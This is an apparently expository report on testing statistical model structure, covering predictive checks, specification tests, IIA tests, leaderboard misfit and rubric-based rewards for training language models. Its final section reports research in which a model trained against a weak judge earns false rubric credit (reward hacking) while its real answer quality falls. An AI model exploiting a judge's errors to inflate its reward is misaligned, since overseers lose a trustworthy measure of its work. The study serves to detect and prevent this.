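Even a well-chosen statistic loses some power when the model is fitted to the same data used to check it. In the question-answering example, the ten answers that are neither correct nor complete pull the prediction for their own group up from −1 to −0.81 and raise the fitted noise from 0.1 to 0.135. If the designer fits the model to the other 990 answers and then predicts these ten, the distance grows from 17 standard deviations to 28.

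### Checks on held-out data

A holdout predictive check fits the model to one part of the data, then compares data simulated from the fitted model with the rest. Moran and colleagues prove that its p-values are calibrated in large samples for a broad class of statistics. In the normal–Cauchy example, the average of the held-out data is usually far from that of the data used for fitting, and the check rejects the normal model with probability approaching one.

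The holdout check also detects overfitting, where a model fits the noise in its data. Moran and colleagues fitted a regression with 100 coefficients to 50 observations. When the prior barely restricted the coefficients, the estimates were poor and the holdout check rejected the model, but the ordinary check gave p-values close to 0.5.

Splitting the data leaves less for fitting and for testing. If the designer of the additive reward divides the 1,000 answers at random, each half has about five answers that are neither correct nor complete, and the distance drops from 17 standard deviations to about 12. That is still far more than enough to detect the misfit here, but the loss could matter with a smaller misfit or fewer answers.

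Li and Huggins (2022), in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*, study the same kind of split and find that its power can stay below one, however much data there is, when the fitted model gets the expected value of the statistic right. They fitted a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, to simulated counts whose variance was 201 times their mean. With the sample average as the statistic, the ordinary check had almost no power, while a single split detected the misfit about 90% of the time, even in large samples.

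Their solution is a divided check. The analyst splits the data into k parts, runs a separate holdout check within each, and tests whether the k p-values are uniformly distributed, as they should be if the model is right. For large data sets and regular models, they suggest setting k to about N⁰·⁴⁹, where N is the number of cases. With 5,000 cases, that gives 64 parts of about 78 cases each. In the Poisson experiment, the power of the divided check reached one as the sample grew.

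Neither kind of split helps if the statistic contains no information about the misfit. The additive model correctly predicts the overall mean grade for new answers from the same source. It also correctly predicts how much that mean varies between samples, because its noise term includes the misfit. So a check on the overall mean will pass however the designer splits the data.

The split should also match the intended use. Li and Huggins recommend holding out whole groups to test assumptions about differences between groups, and holding out cases within each group to test assumptions about individual cases. A designer who plans to use a reward on new topics should hold out entire topics. If the reward will score next year's answers, the most recent existing answers make a better test set than a random sample.

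### When an uncalibrated check is enough

Gelman does not consider the lack of calibration a defect. In *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks* (Gelman, 2014), he interprets the p-value directly as the probability that replicated data would be more extreme than the observed data. A value of 0.5 for the overall mean is therefore correct, because the fitted model reproduces that mean. He prefers graphs to p-values, and distinguishes rejecting a model at a fixed error rate from exploring where it fits badly.

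Blei's lecture notes give similar advice. Analysts who worry about using the data twice should hold some out, those who worry about calibration should use graphs, and nobody should base a decision like a rocket launch on these checks. Li and Huggins are less satisfied with graphs, because a plot that compares real data with simulations from a model fitted to the same data has the same bias towards agreement and is just as hard to interpret.

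Much of the disagreement is about what the check is for. An ordinary check is convenient for finding faults, and an extreme result deserves attention because fitting usually makes the simulated data look more like the real data. A p-value near 0.5 is much harder to interpret, since the fit may have guaranteed it. A team that intends to approve a reward or monitor because it passed the check should use held-out data and a statistic that would change if the misfit in question were present.

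### Uniform parametrization checks

Holding out data solves the calibration problem, but the analyst still has to devise a statistic for each suspected misfit. *Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks* (Covington and Miller, 2025) offers default tests that apply to most Bayesian models and use all the data.

Their method rewrites every random quantity in the model in terms of a number between 0 and 1, called a u-value. For the additive reward, the u-value of an answer is

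u = Φ((Y − w₀ − w₁A − w₂C) / σ),

where Y is the grade, σ is the noise standard deviation and Φ converts a standard normal value into the probability of a lower one. An answer graded exactly as the model predicts has u = 0.5, and one graded far above the prediction has u close to 1. The parameters have u-values too, which show where they fall within their prior distributions.

If the prior and the model are both right, the u-values from a single posterior draw are independent and uniformly distributed, whatever the sample size. The analyst can therefore apply standard tests to them:

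- Is any u-value extremely close to 0 or 1? This can reveal outliers or a poor prior.
- Are the u-values for the data uniform as a group? If not, the assumed noise distribution may be wrong.
- Do u-values depend on each other, for example from one day to the next?
- Do they depend on a variable that the model leaves out, such as topic? This amounts to a test of sufficiency.

In the question-answering example, the ten answers that are neither correct nor complete have u-values above 0.9999. Comparing correct and incorrect answers also reveals the misfit, even though the mean grades of both groups match the model, because the default two-group test compares ranks instead of means. Of the 100 incorrect answers, 90 have fairly low u-values and ten have extremely high ones, which balance in the mean but not in the ranks. A randomly chosen incorrect answer has a higher u-value than a randomly chosen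 correct one about 34% of the time instead of 50%, a difference of about five standard errors with these group sizes.

A single posterior draw is partly random, so Covington and Miller repeat each test on many draws. These draws all come from the same data, so pooling their u-values as if they were independent would be wrong. They combine the resulting p-values p₁, …, p_T with a formula designed for dependent tests:

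p* = 1 − F( (1/T) Σ tan((0.5 − pₜ)π) ),

where F is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Cauchy distribution. In their experiments, the false-alarm rate was close to the chosen threshold for thresholds below 5%.

A failed test does not always point to the part of the model that is wrong. In one time-series example, noise with extreme values makes the model greatly overestimate its noise parameter, so that parameter's u-value also looks suspicious. Covington and Miller find that the strongest departures usually correspond to the actual fault. It still helps to confirm the cause with a statistic chosen to test for it.

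### Checking whether extra structure is needed

When several models pass their checks, a posterior predictive null check helps the designer choose between them. It simulates data from a simpler model and runs them through the check for a more complex one. If the simulated data pass, the check gives no evidence that the extra complexity is needed.

*Posterior Predictive Null Checks* (Moran, Cunningham and Blei, 2021) demonstrates this with points that form three clusters. The paper fits models with one, two, three and four clusters, and uses each model's own measure of fit as the statistic. All four models pass the ordinary check, even on held-out data. The one-cluster model passes by making its single cluster wide enough to cover all the points, much as the additive reward passes a check of overall spread by increasing its noise.

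Data simulated from the one- and two-cluster models failed the null check for three clusters, so the third cluster described structure that those models lacked. Data simulated from the three-cluster model passed the null check for four clusters, so the fourth cluster added nothing that this statistic could detect.

A designer considering a third criterion, such as style, for the question-answering reward could do the same. If grades simulated from the two-criterion model pass the check for the three-criterion model, the new criterion may not be worth adding. This result applies only to the chosen statistic, since style could matter for medical questions without affecting the overall fit. A null check also cannot show that either model is right, so the ordinary check is still needed.

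### Using a language model to propose statistics

Thinking of good statistics takes knowledge of both the model and the subject. Li, Vajipey and colleagues (2024), in *CriticAL*, hand this task to a language model and leave the verdict to simulation. Their system works as follows:

1. The language model receives a description of the data set, including its column names, and the statistical model written as a program. It does not see the data.
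2. It proposes statistics, usually 24 in these experiments, and writes each one as a short Python function that returns a number.
3. The system runs every function on the real data and on data simulated from the fitted model, and calculates a p-value.
4. It corrects the p-values for the number of statistics and keeps those that remain significant.
5. The language model describes each remaining discrepancy in words, for a person or another AI system that will revise the model.

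Without a correction, 24 independent tests with a 5% threshold would produce at least one false alarm 71% of the time. CriticAL uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each p-value has to be below about 0.002. Estimating p-values that small requires thousands of simulated data sets, but generating them takes little compute once the model has been fitted. The correction covers only the statistics in one run, so a designer who keeps asking for new proposals until one is significant has to count the proposals from every run.

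Li and colleagues tested the system on simulated measurements of radon, a radioactive gas, in houses. The true level depended on the uranium in the ground and the floor where it was measured, but the model that the system had to criticise left out the floor. The data also contained two irrelevant columns, county and soil. Of 20 proposed criticisms, five were significant, and four of these identified the floor. The fifth was that the model did not reproduce the range of radon levels, which was correct but did not identify a cause. A language model that criticised the predictions without a statistical test made generic suggestions, and revisions based on them often also added the irrelevant columns.

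In a larger experiment, the researchers paired simulated data sets with either the right model or one that lacked an important feature of the data. One such flawed model used a normal distribution for data with more extreme values than that distribution would produce. CriticAL's false-alarm rate stayed close to the chosen threshold. At every false-alarm rate, it found more of the real misfits than a standard check of the mean and variance did. For data with extreme values, it proposed measuring kurtosis, or how heavy the tails of a distribution are.

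CriticAL also often proposed statistics that compare subgroups, such as the difference in spread between basement and first-floor measurements. These revealed misfits that did not appear when the same statistics were calculated over all the data. Grouping by combination reveals the additive reward's misfit in the same way.

The criticisms also helped improve models that experts had written for real data sets. A second language model revised each expert model, and in 82% of cases the revision predicted better than the original by more than two standard errors. Li and colleagues counted only the best of several revisions for each data set, which probably makes the improvement look somewhat larger. Compared with revisions based only on the model's program, revisions that used CriticAL's criticisms were better by the same margin on 53% of data sets and worse on 29%.

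These experiments used GPT-4 Turbo, a model from early 2024. Newer, more capable models may well propose better statistics, and the protection against false alarms does not depend on the proposing model's capability. To use the method on a reward, a designer would need a program that simulates grades from the assumed structure, and a table with the marks, the grades and any other recorded facts about each answer. A proposed statistic can group the answers by whether their sources are real only if someone has recorded that.

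Keeping the data hidden prevents the language model from choosing statistics to fit chance patterns, but it also hides obvious problems. In one case, a model of plant growth predicted negative values for a quantity that cannot be negative, and CriticAL did not give useful advice about it. A plot of simulated grades from the additive reward would immediately show a similar fault, because ten of them lie around −0.8 on a scale that should start at 0.

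## Testing the assumed structure against a looser one

Unlike a simulation-based check, a specification test needs a second model for comparison. This can be a looser version of the assumed structure, such as the same weighted sum with one more term. If the assumed structure is right, the extra term should get a weight near zero, and the other estimates should barely change. If that weight or those changes are too large to be noise, that is evidence of misfit.

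### Adding the missing term

A looser version of the additive reward is

Y = w₀ + w₁A + w₂C + w₃AC + noise.

The interaction term AC lets the value of correctness depend on whether the answer is complete. The additive structure is the special case w₃ = 0, which statisticians call the null hypothesis.

Take the same 1,000 answers and expert grades as before, with grading noise of standard deviation 0.1. The additive reward explains about 89% of the variance in the grades, and the interaction raises this only to 94%. But the estimate of w₃ is about 1, and its standard error is

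0.1 × √(1/810 + 1/90 + 1/90 + 1/10) = 0.035,

so the estimate is about 28 standard errors from zero. Noise alone would rarely take it beyond two. Explained variance changes so little because a sum can fit 990 of the 1,000 answers perfectly, apart from the noise. The evidence against it comes from comparing those answers with the ten that are neither correct nor complete.

A smaller random sample may contain no such answers, and then no test can show that the additive form is wrong. With 100 answers, the chance of this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. In such a sample, AC equals A + C − 1 exactly, so most software will drop the new term or report an error.

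If there is one doubly flawed answer, w₃ is typically nine standard errors from zero, but the conclusion then depends on a single grade. Choosing 25 answers from each of the four combinations is better. The standard error is then 0.04, so 100 chosen answers are almost as informative as 1,000 random ones.

### RESET

A designer who suspects a particular interaction can add it. RESET, the Regression Equation Specification Error Test, is for a designer with no particular suspect. James Ramsey developed it in his doctoral thesis in 1968. The extra terms are powers of the model's own predictions:

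1. Fit the assumed sum and calculate the prediction Ŷ for each case.
2. Fit it again with Ŷ², and often Ŷ³, as additional terms.
3. Calculate F = [(S₀ − S₁)/q] / [S₁/(n − k)], where S₀ and S₁ are the sums of squared residuals before and after, q is the number of added terms, n the number of cases and k the number of weights in the larger model.
4. Compare F with the F distribution with q and n − k degrees of freedom.

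In the example, squaring −0.81 + 0.9A + 0.9C gives 1.62AC plus terms already in the sum, because A² = A for a yes-or-no mark. RESET therefore adds the right interaction without the analyst having to specify it. F is about 810, roughly the square of 28.

RESET is much weaker when the misfit is only weakly related to the prediction. Suppose brevity raises grades on simple questions and lowers them by the same amount on difficult ones, and the two kinds of question are equally common. The fitted weight of brevity is then zero, so neither Ŷ nor its powers contain any information about brevity, and RESET would miss the misfit however large it was.

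### Hausman's comparison of two estimators

Another approach is to estimate the same weight in two ways. One estimator is efficient, meaning as precise as possible, if the assumed structure is right, but may be wrong otherwise. The second is less precise but stays valid under weaker assumptions. The test statistic is

H = (θ̂₁ − θ̂₀)² / (Var θ̂₁ − Var θ̂₀),

where θ̂₀ is the efficient estimate and θ̂₁ the other one. If the structure is right, H approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which exceeds 3.84 in 5% of cases. For several weights at once, the same formula uses vectors and covariance matrices.

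Both estimates come from the same data, so the denominator ought to include their covariance. Hausman (1978), in *Specification Tests in Econometrics*, avoids having to estimate that covariance by showing that an efficient estimator has zero covariance with its difference from an inefficient one. Otherwise, adding or subtracting a small multiple of that difference would give a more precise estimator, and the original would not have been efficient.

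In the question-answering example, the weight of correctness is 0.90 in the additive fit to all the answers and 1.00 among complete answers only. With noise of 0.1, the standard errors are 0.01054 and 0.01111. The standard error of the difference is √(0.01111² − 0.01054²) = 0.0035, so the estimates are 28 standard errors apart, as in the interaction test. A designer who treated the estimates as independent would find them only 6.5 standard errors apart.

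Hausman's test detects a misfit only if it affects the two estimates differently. For example, if correct answers also tend to cite better sources, and experts reward good sources, both estimates may overstate the value of correctness by the same amount, in which case the test would miss the error.

### The Sargan–Hansen test of surplus restrictions

A structure sometimes implies more conditions than the designer needs to fit it, and the designer can test the extra ones. This usually involves instruments, which are variables that change a feature but affect the outcome only through that feature.

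Suppose the marks for coverage partly reflect how well an answer is written, so an ordinary fit would not separate the two. The designer randomly selects some prompts and adds an instruction to address every part of the question, and separately raises the length limit for a random selection of prompts. Each change raises average coverage by 0.2. The instruction raises the average grade by 0.18, which implies a weight on coverage of 0.18/0.2 = 0.9. The higher limit raises the average grade by 0.06, which implies a weight of 0.3.

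One instrument is enough to estimate one weight, so the second is extra. If the gap is too large to be noise, some assumption is wrong. Graders may dislike long answers, so the limit also affects grades directly, or the value of coverage may differ between answers.

John Denis Sargan proposed the test in 1958. The designer fits the weights with all the instruments, regresses the residuals on the instruments and calculates J = nR², where R² is the share of residual variance that the instruments explain. If all the restrictions hold, J approximately follows a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of surplus instruments. Lars Peter Hansen extended the test in 1982 to any model that requires certain averages to be zero:

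J = n ḡ′S⁻¹ḡ,

where ḡ contains those averages at the fitted parameters and S is the covariance matrix of the quantities averaged. Neither version works without a surplus, and both can miss instruments that are wrong in the same way. If the instruction and the higher limit both made answers tedious, the two estimates could agree and both be too low.

### White's information matrix test

For models fitted by maximum likelihood, Halbert White's 1982 test compares two measures of how much information the data contain about the parameters. The first is the average of ss′, where s is the gradient of one case's log-likelihood and shows how the fit to that case would change with each parameter. The second is minus the average of the log-likelihood's second derivatives. If the model is right, the two should be equal, so the test checks whether their difference is larger than chance would explain.

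In the additive reward, the gradient for the weight of correctness is uA/σ², and minus the second derivative is A/σ². Here u is the residual, σ² is the noise variance, and A is 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones. The average squared gradient equals the average of minus the second derivative only if the mean squared residual among correct answers is σ². In the example, the fitted σ² is 0.018, and the mean squared residual is 0.011 among correct answers and 0.083 among incorrect ones. The additive reward assumes equal noise everywhere, but the residuals of incorrect answers are far more spread out than those of correct ones.

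The test therefore detects residuals that vary more in some cases than in others, and its other components detect skewed or heavy-tailed residuals. It cannot distinguish a wrong sum from graders who really disagree more about incorrect answers. If each combination had 25 answers, the comparison above would detect nothing, because the best sum would miss every group's average by the same 0.25. The full test also tends to be unreliable in small samples.

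### The Lagrange multiplier test

The looser model can be hard to fit, especially if it has many parameters. The Lagrange multiplier test, or score test, requires only the assumed structure. It measures how steeply the log-likelihood would rise if an extra parameter moved away from its assumed value. The statistic is

LM = s′V⁻¹s,

where s is now the total gradient with respect to the extra parameters and V is its covariance matrix. It has one degree of freedom for each extra parameter. For a weighted sum, the designer can regress the residuals on the old and new terms together and calculate LM = nR². In the example, the interaction explains 45% of the additive reward's residual variance, so LM is about 448.

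Two related tests require more fitting. The Wald test fits the looser model, divides the new weight by its standard error and squares the result, which gives 810. The likelihood ratio test fits both models and doubles the gain in log-likelihood, which gives 1,000 × ln(0.0181/0.01) = 593. The three statistics nearly agree in large samples when the misfit is small. Here they differ because the misfit is large, but all are far above 3.84.

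Score tests also suit benchmarks with many questions, because one fit is enough to test any number of suspected terms. They mainly detect the departures that the extra parameters describe, and they can mislead if the looser model is also wrong, as Bera, Montes-Rojas and Sosa-Escudero (2009) point out in *General Specification Testing with Locally Misspecified Models*. For instance, a test for differences between topics could give a significant result only because doubly flawed answers are more common in some topics.

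### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Choice modellers have long tried to test a structural assumption called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), under which the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. Suppose half of commuters drive and half take a red bus. A company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. Under IIA, the odds between the car and the red bus stay at 1 to 1, so each option must get a third of the commuters. In reality, about half would still drive, and the two buses would share the rest.

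The multinomial logit model, which economists use for choices among several options, assumes IIA. If option i has utility uᵢ, its probability in a set C is

P(i | C) = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ), with the sum over all j in C.

In the logit model, the ratio of the probabilities of choosing options i and j is exp(uᵢ − uⱼ), whatever else is in the set. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). With only two options, the logit is the Bradley–Terry model. Seshadri and Ugander (2020) write in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* that the logit is the only choice model that satisfies IIA, but that people often adopt it simply because it is easy to work with.

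Hausman and McFadden (1981), in *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model*, turned the assumption into a comparison of two estimators. If IIA holds, removing an option and everyone who chose it should leave the coefficients of the remaining choices unchanged, apart from noise. The steps are:

1. Fit the logit to all the choices, which gives coefficients θ̂_C.
2. Remove one or more options, keep only the people who chose one of the rest, and fit the logit again, which gives θ̂_A.
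3. Calculate T = (θ̂_A − θ̂_C)′ [cov(θ̂_A) − cov(θ̂_C)]⁻¹ (θ̂_A − θ̂_C), using only the coefficients that appear in both fits.
4. Compare T with a chi-squared distribution that normally has one degree of freedom for each coefficient compared.

They applied it to 1,408 households that had an electric clothes dryer, a gas dryer or none. When they removed the households without a dryer, the coefficient on operating cost nearly tripled, from −0.013 to −0.036, while the one on purchase cost stayed at −0.016. T was 20.9 with six degrees of freedom, and a value that large would occur less than 1% of the time if the logit were correct. The implied rate at which households discounted future savings also fell, from about 120% a year in the full model to about 40% in the restricted one.

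A rejection can also come from missing or badly measured variables, so it doesn't prove that IIA is the problem. Hausman and McFadden therefore fitted a nested logit, a looser model that groups similar options. Its parameter λ is 1 if IIA holds and smaller if the grouped options are closer substitutes. Grouping the two dryers gave λ = 0.36. The Wald, likelihood ratio and Lagrange multiplier statistics were 26.7, 6.8 and 5.65, so all three tests rejected λ = 1 at the 5% level, the Wald test much more strongly than the other two.

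### Why the Hausman–McFadden test has a poor reputation

The estimated covariance matrices can make T negative, which is impossible for a chi-squared variable. Hausman and McFadden suggest another estimate of the matrices that avoids this, and in their experience the corrected value was always small. The analyst must also choose which option to remove. In the dryer example, removing the electric dryers instead gave T = 94.1.

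The false-alarm rate is a more serious problem. Hausman and McFadden calculated it exactly for an artificial example with 1,000 choices and found it very close to the intended 5%. Fry and Harris (1993), in *A Monte Carlo Study of Tests for the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives*, simulated a different case with 250 to 1,000 people choosing among three options. The rate was erratic and often too high, especially when they removed the least popular option.

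Later simulations showed that the accuracy of such tests depends on how explanatory variables are distributed. Cheng and Long (2007), in *Testing for IIA in the Multinomial Logit Model*, concluded that tests that remove options are unsatisfactory for applied work. A designer who still wants to use one should first simulate choices from the fitted logit, using the real explanatory variables, and count how often the test wrongly rejects the logit.

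### Testing one score per model on 1.8 million votes

Comparing the logit with a specific looser model doesn't require removing options, and it works well if there is a good reason to expect a particular misfit. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous language models. The site's leaderboard ranks the models by their Bradley–Terry scores.

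When two options are nearly identical, people compare them on the few details that differ, so the better one should win more often than the scores imply. Bakshi and colleagues therefore used the looser form

log odds = k(sᵢ − sⱼ),

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the two scores and k is 1 for unrelated models. They classified the pairs by family before looking at the votes. Without this step, a separate k for every pair would be impossible to distinguish from the scores.

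With ties removed, k was 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes of one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same laboratory. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. The likelihood ratio statistic was 178 with three degrees of freedom, or 104 after correcting for votes that varied more than the statistical model assumes. Both values are above the 5% threshold of 7.8.

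The correction hardly changed the leaderboard. No model moved by more than 8 points on the Arena's rating scale, and no two related models swapped places, because about 89% of votes were between unrelated models. The ranking therefore didn't reveal the misfit, but a laboratory that used the uncorrected scores to predict how often its new version would beat the old one would get odds too close to even.

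IIA concerns how a third option affects the choice between two others, so votes between two answers cannot test it. Bakshi and colleagues therefore had four language models choose among three answers, and sometimes made one answer a near-copy of another. When choices were pooled over 200 prompts, the near-copy took votes mostly from the answer it resembled, as in the blue bus example. The effect was much smaller within individual prompts, and its average was not clearly different from zero. One possible reason is that related models do well on the same prompts. Pooled choices can then violate IIA even if the choices on each prompt satisfy it.

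*Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) uses an even looser alternative, a separate win rate for every pair of models. If these raw rates predict held-out comparisons better than the Bradley–Terry scores do, the Bradley–Terry form is suspect. The opposite result is weaker evidence, because raw rates from a few comparisons are noisy and can predict worse than the Bradley–Terry scores even when the Bradley–Terry form is wrong.

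### No test is strong against every misfit

*A Consistent Conditional Moment Test of Functional Form* (Bierens, 1990) shows how to build a test of a regression's form that is consistent against every departure from that form, meaning that the probability of detecting any fixed misfit approaches one as the sample grows.

If the assumed form is right, the residuals average zero for every combination of features, so they are uncorrelated with any function of the features. A wrong form leaves residuals that are correlated with exp(t′X) for almost every choice of the numbers t, where X contains the features. *Asymptotic theory of integrated conditional moment tests* (1997) studies a test that combines these correlations over many values of t, and proves that with normal noise no other test is uniformly more powerful. The test's critical values depend on the data, but Dominguez (2005) shows that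 they can be computed with the bootstrap, which generates artificial samples from the fitted model and its residuals.

Consistency says little about the sample that a designer actually has. Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, considers tests of whether data follow a given distribution, and treats each kind of departure as a direction. Let α be the false-alarm rate, and let gᵢ be the most by which the test's power exceeds α in direction i, for misfits of up to K standard errors. For any set of mutually unrelated directions,

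Σ gᵢ² ≤ α(1 − α)(exp(K²) − 1).

The right-hand side does not depend on the test or the sample size. With α = 0.05 and K = 2, it is about 2.5. A two-sided test designed for one direction would detect a misfit of this size 52% of the time, which gives g = 0.47. No test can do as well in more than 11 unrelated directions, because 12 × 0.47² is more than 2.5. There are infinitely many directions, so in most of them the power is barely above the false-alarm rate.

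This is consistent with Bierens's result, which holds the misfit fixed while the sample grows, whereas Janssen's concerns misfits that are hard to detect with the sample at hand. Escanciano (2009), in *On the Lack of Power of Omnibus Specification Tests*, finds the same limit for general tests of a regression's form, and adds that analysts usually do not know which kinds of misfit their test detects best. Janssen advises them to find out. For example, the popular Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is mainly sensitive to shifts in the median.

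Testing against a looser structure can take many more answers. For a reward with ten yes-or-no criteria, a weighted sum has 11 weights, including a constant. The criteria have 1,024 combinations, so the average grades can depart from the sum in 1,013 other ways. If the real misfit is a single interaction between two criteria, a joint test of all 45 pairwise interactions needs nearly four times as many answers for 80% power as a test of that interaction alone. A joint test of all 1,013 departures needs about 15 times as many.

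The number of possible departures from IIA grows even faster. Seshadri and Ugander prove that the number of choices needed to test IIA grows at least in proportion to √d, where d is the sum of the sizes of all the sets of options that people may face. With 20 options, √d is about 19 if people only choose between pairs, and about 3,200 if every possible set can occur. A designer should therefore test only the kinds of set that people will face.

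### Calculating the detectable misfit in advance

A designer can work out before collecting any data how large a misfit a test is likely to detect. Hausman and McFadden describe a quick method:

1. Choose a misfit that would matter.
2. Work out what the planned data would look like on average if that misfit were real.
3. Put those average data into the formula for the test statistic. The result is the noncentrality, which measures how far the misfit shifts the statistic.
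4. Look up the power in a noncentral chi-squared distribution, which standard statistical software provides. With one degree of freedom and a 5% threshold, a noncentrality of 7.85 gives 80% power.

In their example with 1,000 choices, the approximate power was usually within about three percentage points of the exact value. Depending on which option they removed, their test detected λ = 0.9 in 23% or 28% of samples, λ = 0.8 in 75% or 80%, and λ = 0.7 in 99%. Passing the test would therefore be weak evidence against a λ of 0.9.

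For the interaction in the additive reward, the noncentrality is (w₃/standard error)². The smallest interaction the test detects 80% of the time is therefore about 2.8 standard errors (√7.85).

| Graded answers | Grading noise | Standard error of w₃ | Smallest w₃ detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 0.1 | 0.035 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 at random | 0.3 | 0.105 | 0.30 |
| 25 from each combination | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
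| 25 from each combination | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| 100 from each combination | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.17 |

The true w₃ is 1, so any of these plans would detect it easily. If correctness added 0.8 to the grade of incomplete answers instead of 0, w₃ would be 0.2. With grading noise of 0.3, only the last plan would detect this with at least 80% power.

*Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) derives how the smallest detectable misfit depends on the amount of data for Bradley–Terry and similar pairwise comparison models that give each item a single score. Misfit here is roughly the typical gap between the real win probabilities and those of the best-fitting model. If every pair of n items has k comparisons, the smallest gap that any test can reliably detect is proportional to 1/√(nk). Halving that gap takes four times as many comparisons per pair.

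## Checking a reward built from separate criteria

A rubric reward scores an answer against a list of criteria written for that prompt. A second language model, the judge, marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is usually a weighted sum of these verdicts. Developers use rubrics to train models on tasks where no program can check the answer, such as giving medical advice.

Let wₖ be the weight of criterion k, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault, and let gₖ be 1 if the judge says that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. Mahmoud and colleagues use the normalised sum

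R = [Σ wₖgₖ (positive weights) + Σ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) (negative weights)] / Σ |wₖ|,

which lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a parent asks about a baby with a fever. The rubric gives 5 points for telling the parent to get urgent care, 3 for explaining how to take a temperature and 2 for suggesting fluids. Recommending aspirin has a weight of −2, which is scored as 2 points for not recommending it. An answer that only tells the parent to get urgent care scores (5 + 2)/12 = 0.58. An answer that covers temperature and fluids but never mentions urgent care also scores (3 + 2 + 2)/12 = 0.58.

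A rubric therefore relies on the same assumptions as the simpler reward for correctness and coverage: that the listed criteria are sufficient and that their scores can be added together. It also relies on the judge. Most of the studies below train with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

### Two faults that look the same during training

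If the reward rises while the answers get worse, the judge may be giving credit for criteria that the answers do not meet, or it may be applying the criteria correctly but the criteria leave out something important. Each fault needs its own fix, a better judge for the first and better criteria for the second. The training curve does not show which fault is present, because it is made up of that judge's verdicts on those criteria.

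Mahmoud and colleagues separate the two faults by changing one thing at a time:

| Comparison | Stays the same | Changes | A gap points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training judge against a stronger panel | Prompts, answers, criteria, weights | The judge | Misapplied criteria |
| Panel with the criteria against panel without them | Prompts, answers, judges | Whether the judges use the criteria | Missing criteria, or a poor way of combining them |

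Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. In each subject, one run used a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and another used a strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B). The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

The weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of verdicts on the untrained model's medical answers, and the strong judge on 92.1%. These figures are a poor guide to agreement later in training, because training favours answers that benefit from the judge's mistakes.

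### The exploitation rate

The exploitation rate is the share of newly earned credit that the panel rejects. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues collect the model's answers to the same 300 test prompts. For each criterion, N is 1 if the training judge gives credit now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and J is 1 if all three panel members reject it. Then

exploitation rate = Σ wNJ / Σ wN,

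with both sums over all prompts and criteria. For example, if four criteria with weights 5, 3, 1 and 1 are newly credited, and the panel rejects those with weights 5 and 1, the rate is 6/10, or 60%. Since one dissenting panel member is enough to keep a credit from counting as false, the true rate of false credit is probably higher.

With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

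The trend in this rate is easier to interpret than its level. Answers vary between checkpoints, so some criteria gain credit by chance, and these chance gains make up a larger share of new credit once the model stops improving. A rising rate is most convincing when the gap between the training reward and the panel's reward is also widening, as it was here.

HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, provided an independent check. The model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.316 by step 450.

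The researchers also sorted 53,447 false credits by cause. In 36% of them, the answer met only part of a multi-part criterion. In 35%, the judge treated an unstated point as stated, and in 29% it accepted a related topic or concept in place of the exact claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were almost identical for both.

Splitting a criterion with several parts makes it easier to judge, but in a weighted sum each part then earns credit on its own. To prevent partial credit, the designer can have the judge mark each part separately but give credit only if all of them pass.

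### A stopping signal without an outside judge

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose the self-internalization gap, which uses only the probabilities that the model in training assigns to text. It measures how closely the model's ordinary answers resemble those it writes when it can see the criteria:

1. Put the criteria in the model's instructions and sample ten answers to each test prompt.
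2. Calculate the average log-probability per token of those answers, once with the criteria in the instructions and once without.
3. Subtract the first figure from the second, and average over all the answers.

The result is normally negative and moves towards zero as the model learns to write such answers unprompted. Within each of the four runs, its correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. Its peak came within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's reward, whereas the training judge's reward peaked at or near the end of every run. A team could therefore use it to decide when to stop training.

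The gap cannot reveal a missing criterion because it is measured against answers written to satisfy the rubric. If the rubric ignores false claims, the gap can close while false claims accumulate.

### When the judge is good but the criteria are not

The second comparison produced the reversal described earlier. When the panel judged with the criteria, it preferred the trained medical model on 85.8% of prompts, but without them it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Both methods gave a clear winner on 432 prompts, and the panel's preference reversed in this way on 304 of them. The medical model had been trained with the strong judge, so misapplied criteria are unlikely to be the main cause of the reversal.

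The judges who worked without the criteria also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

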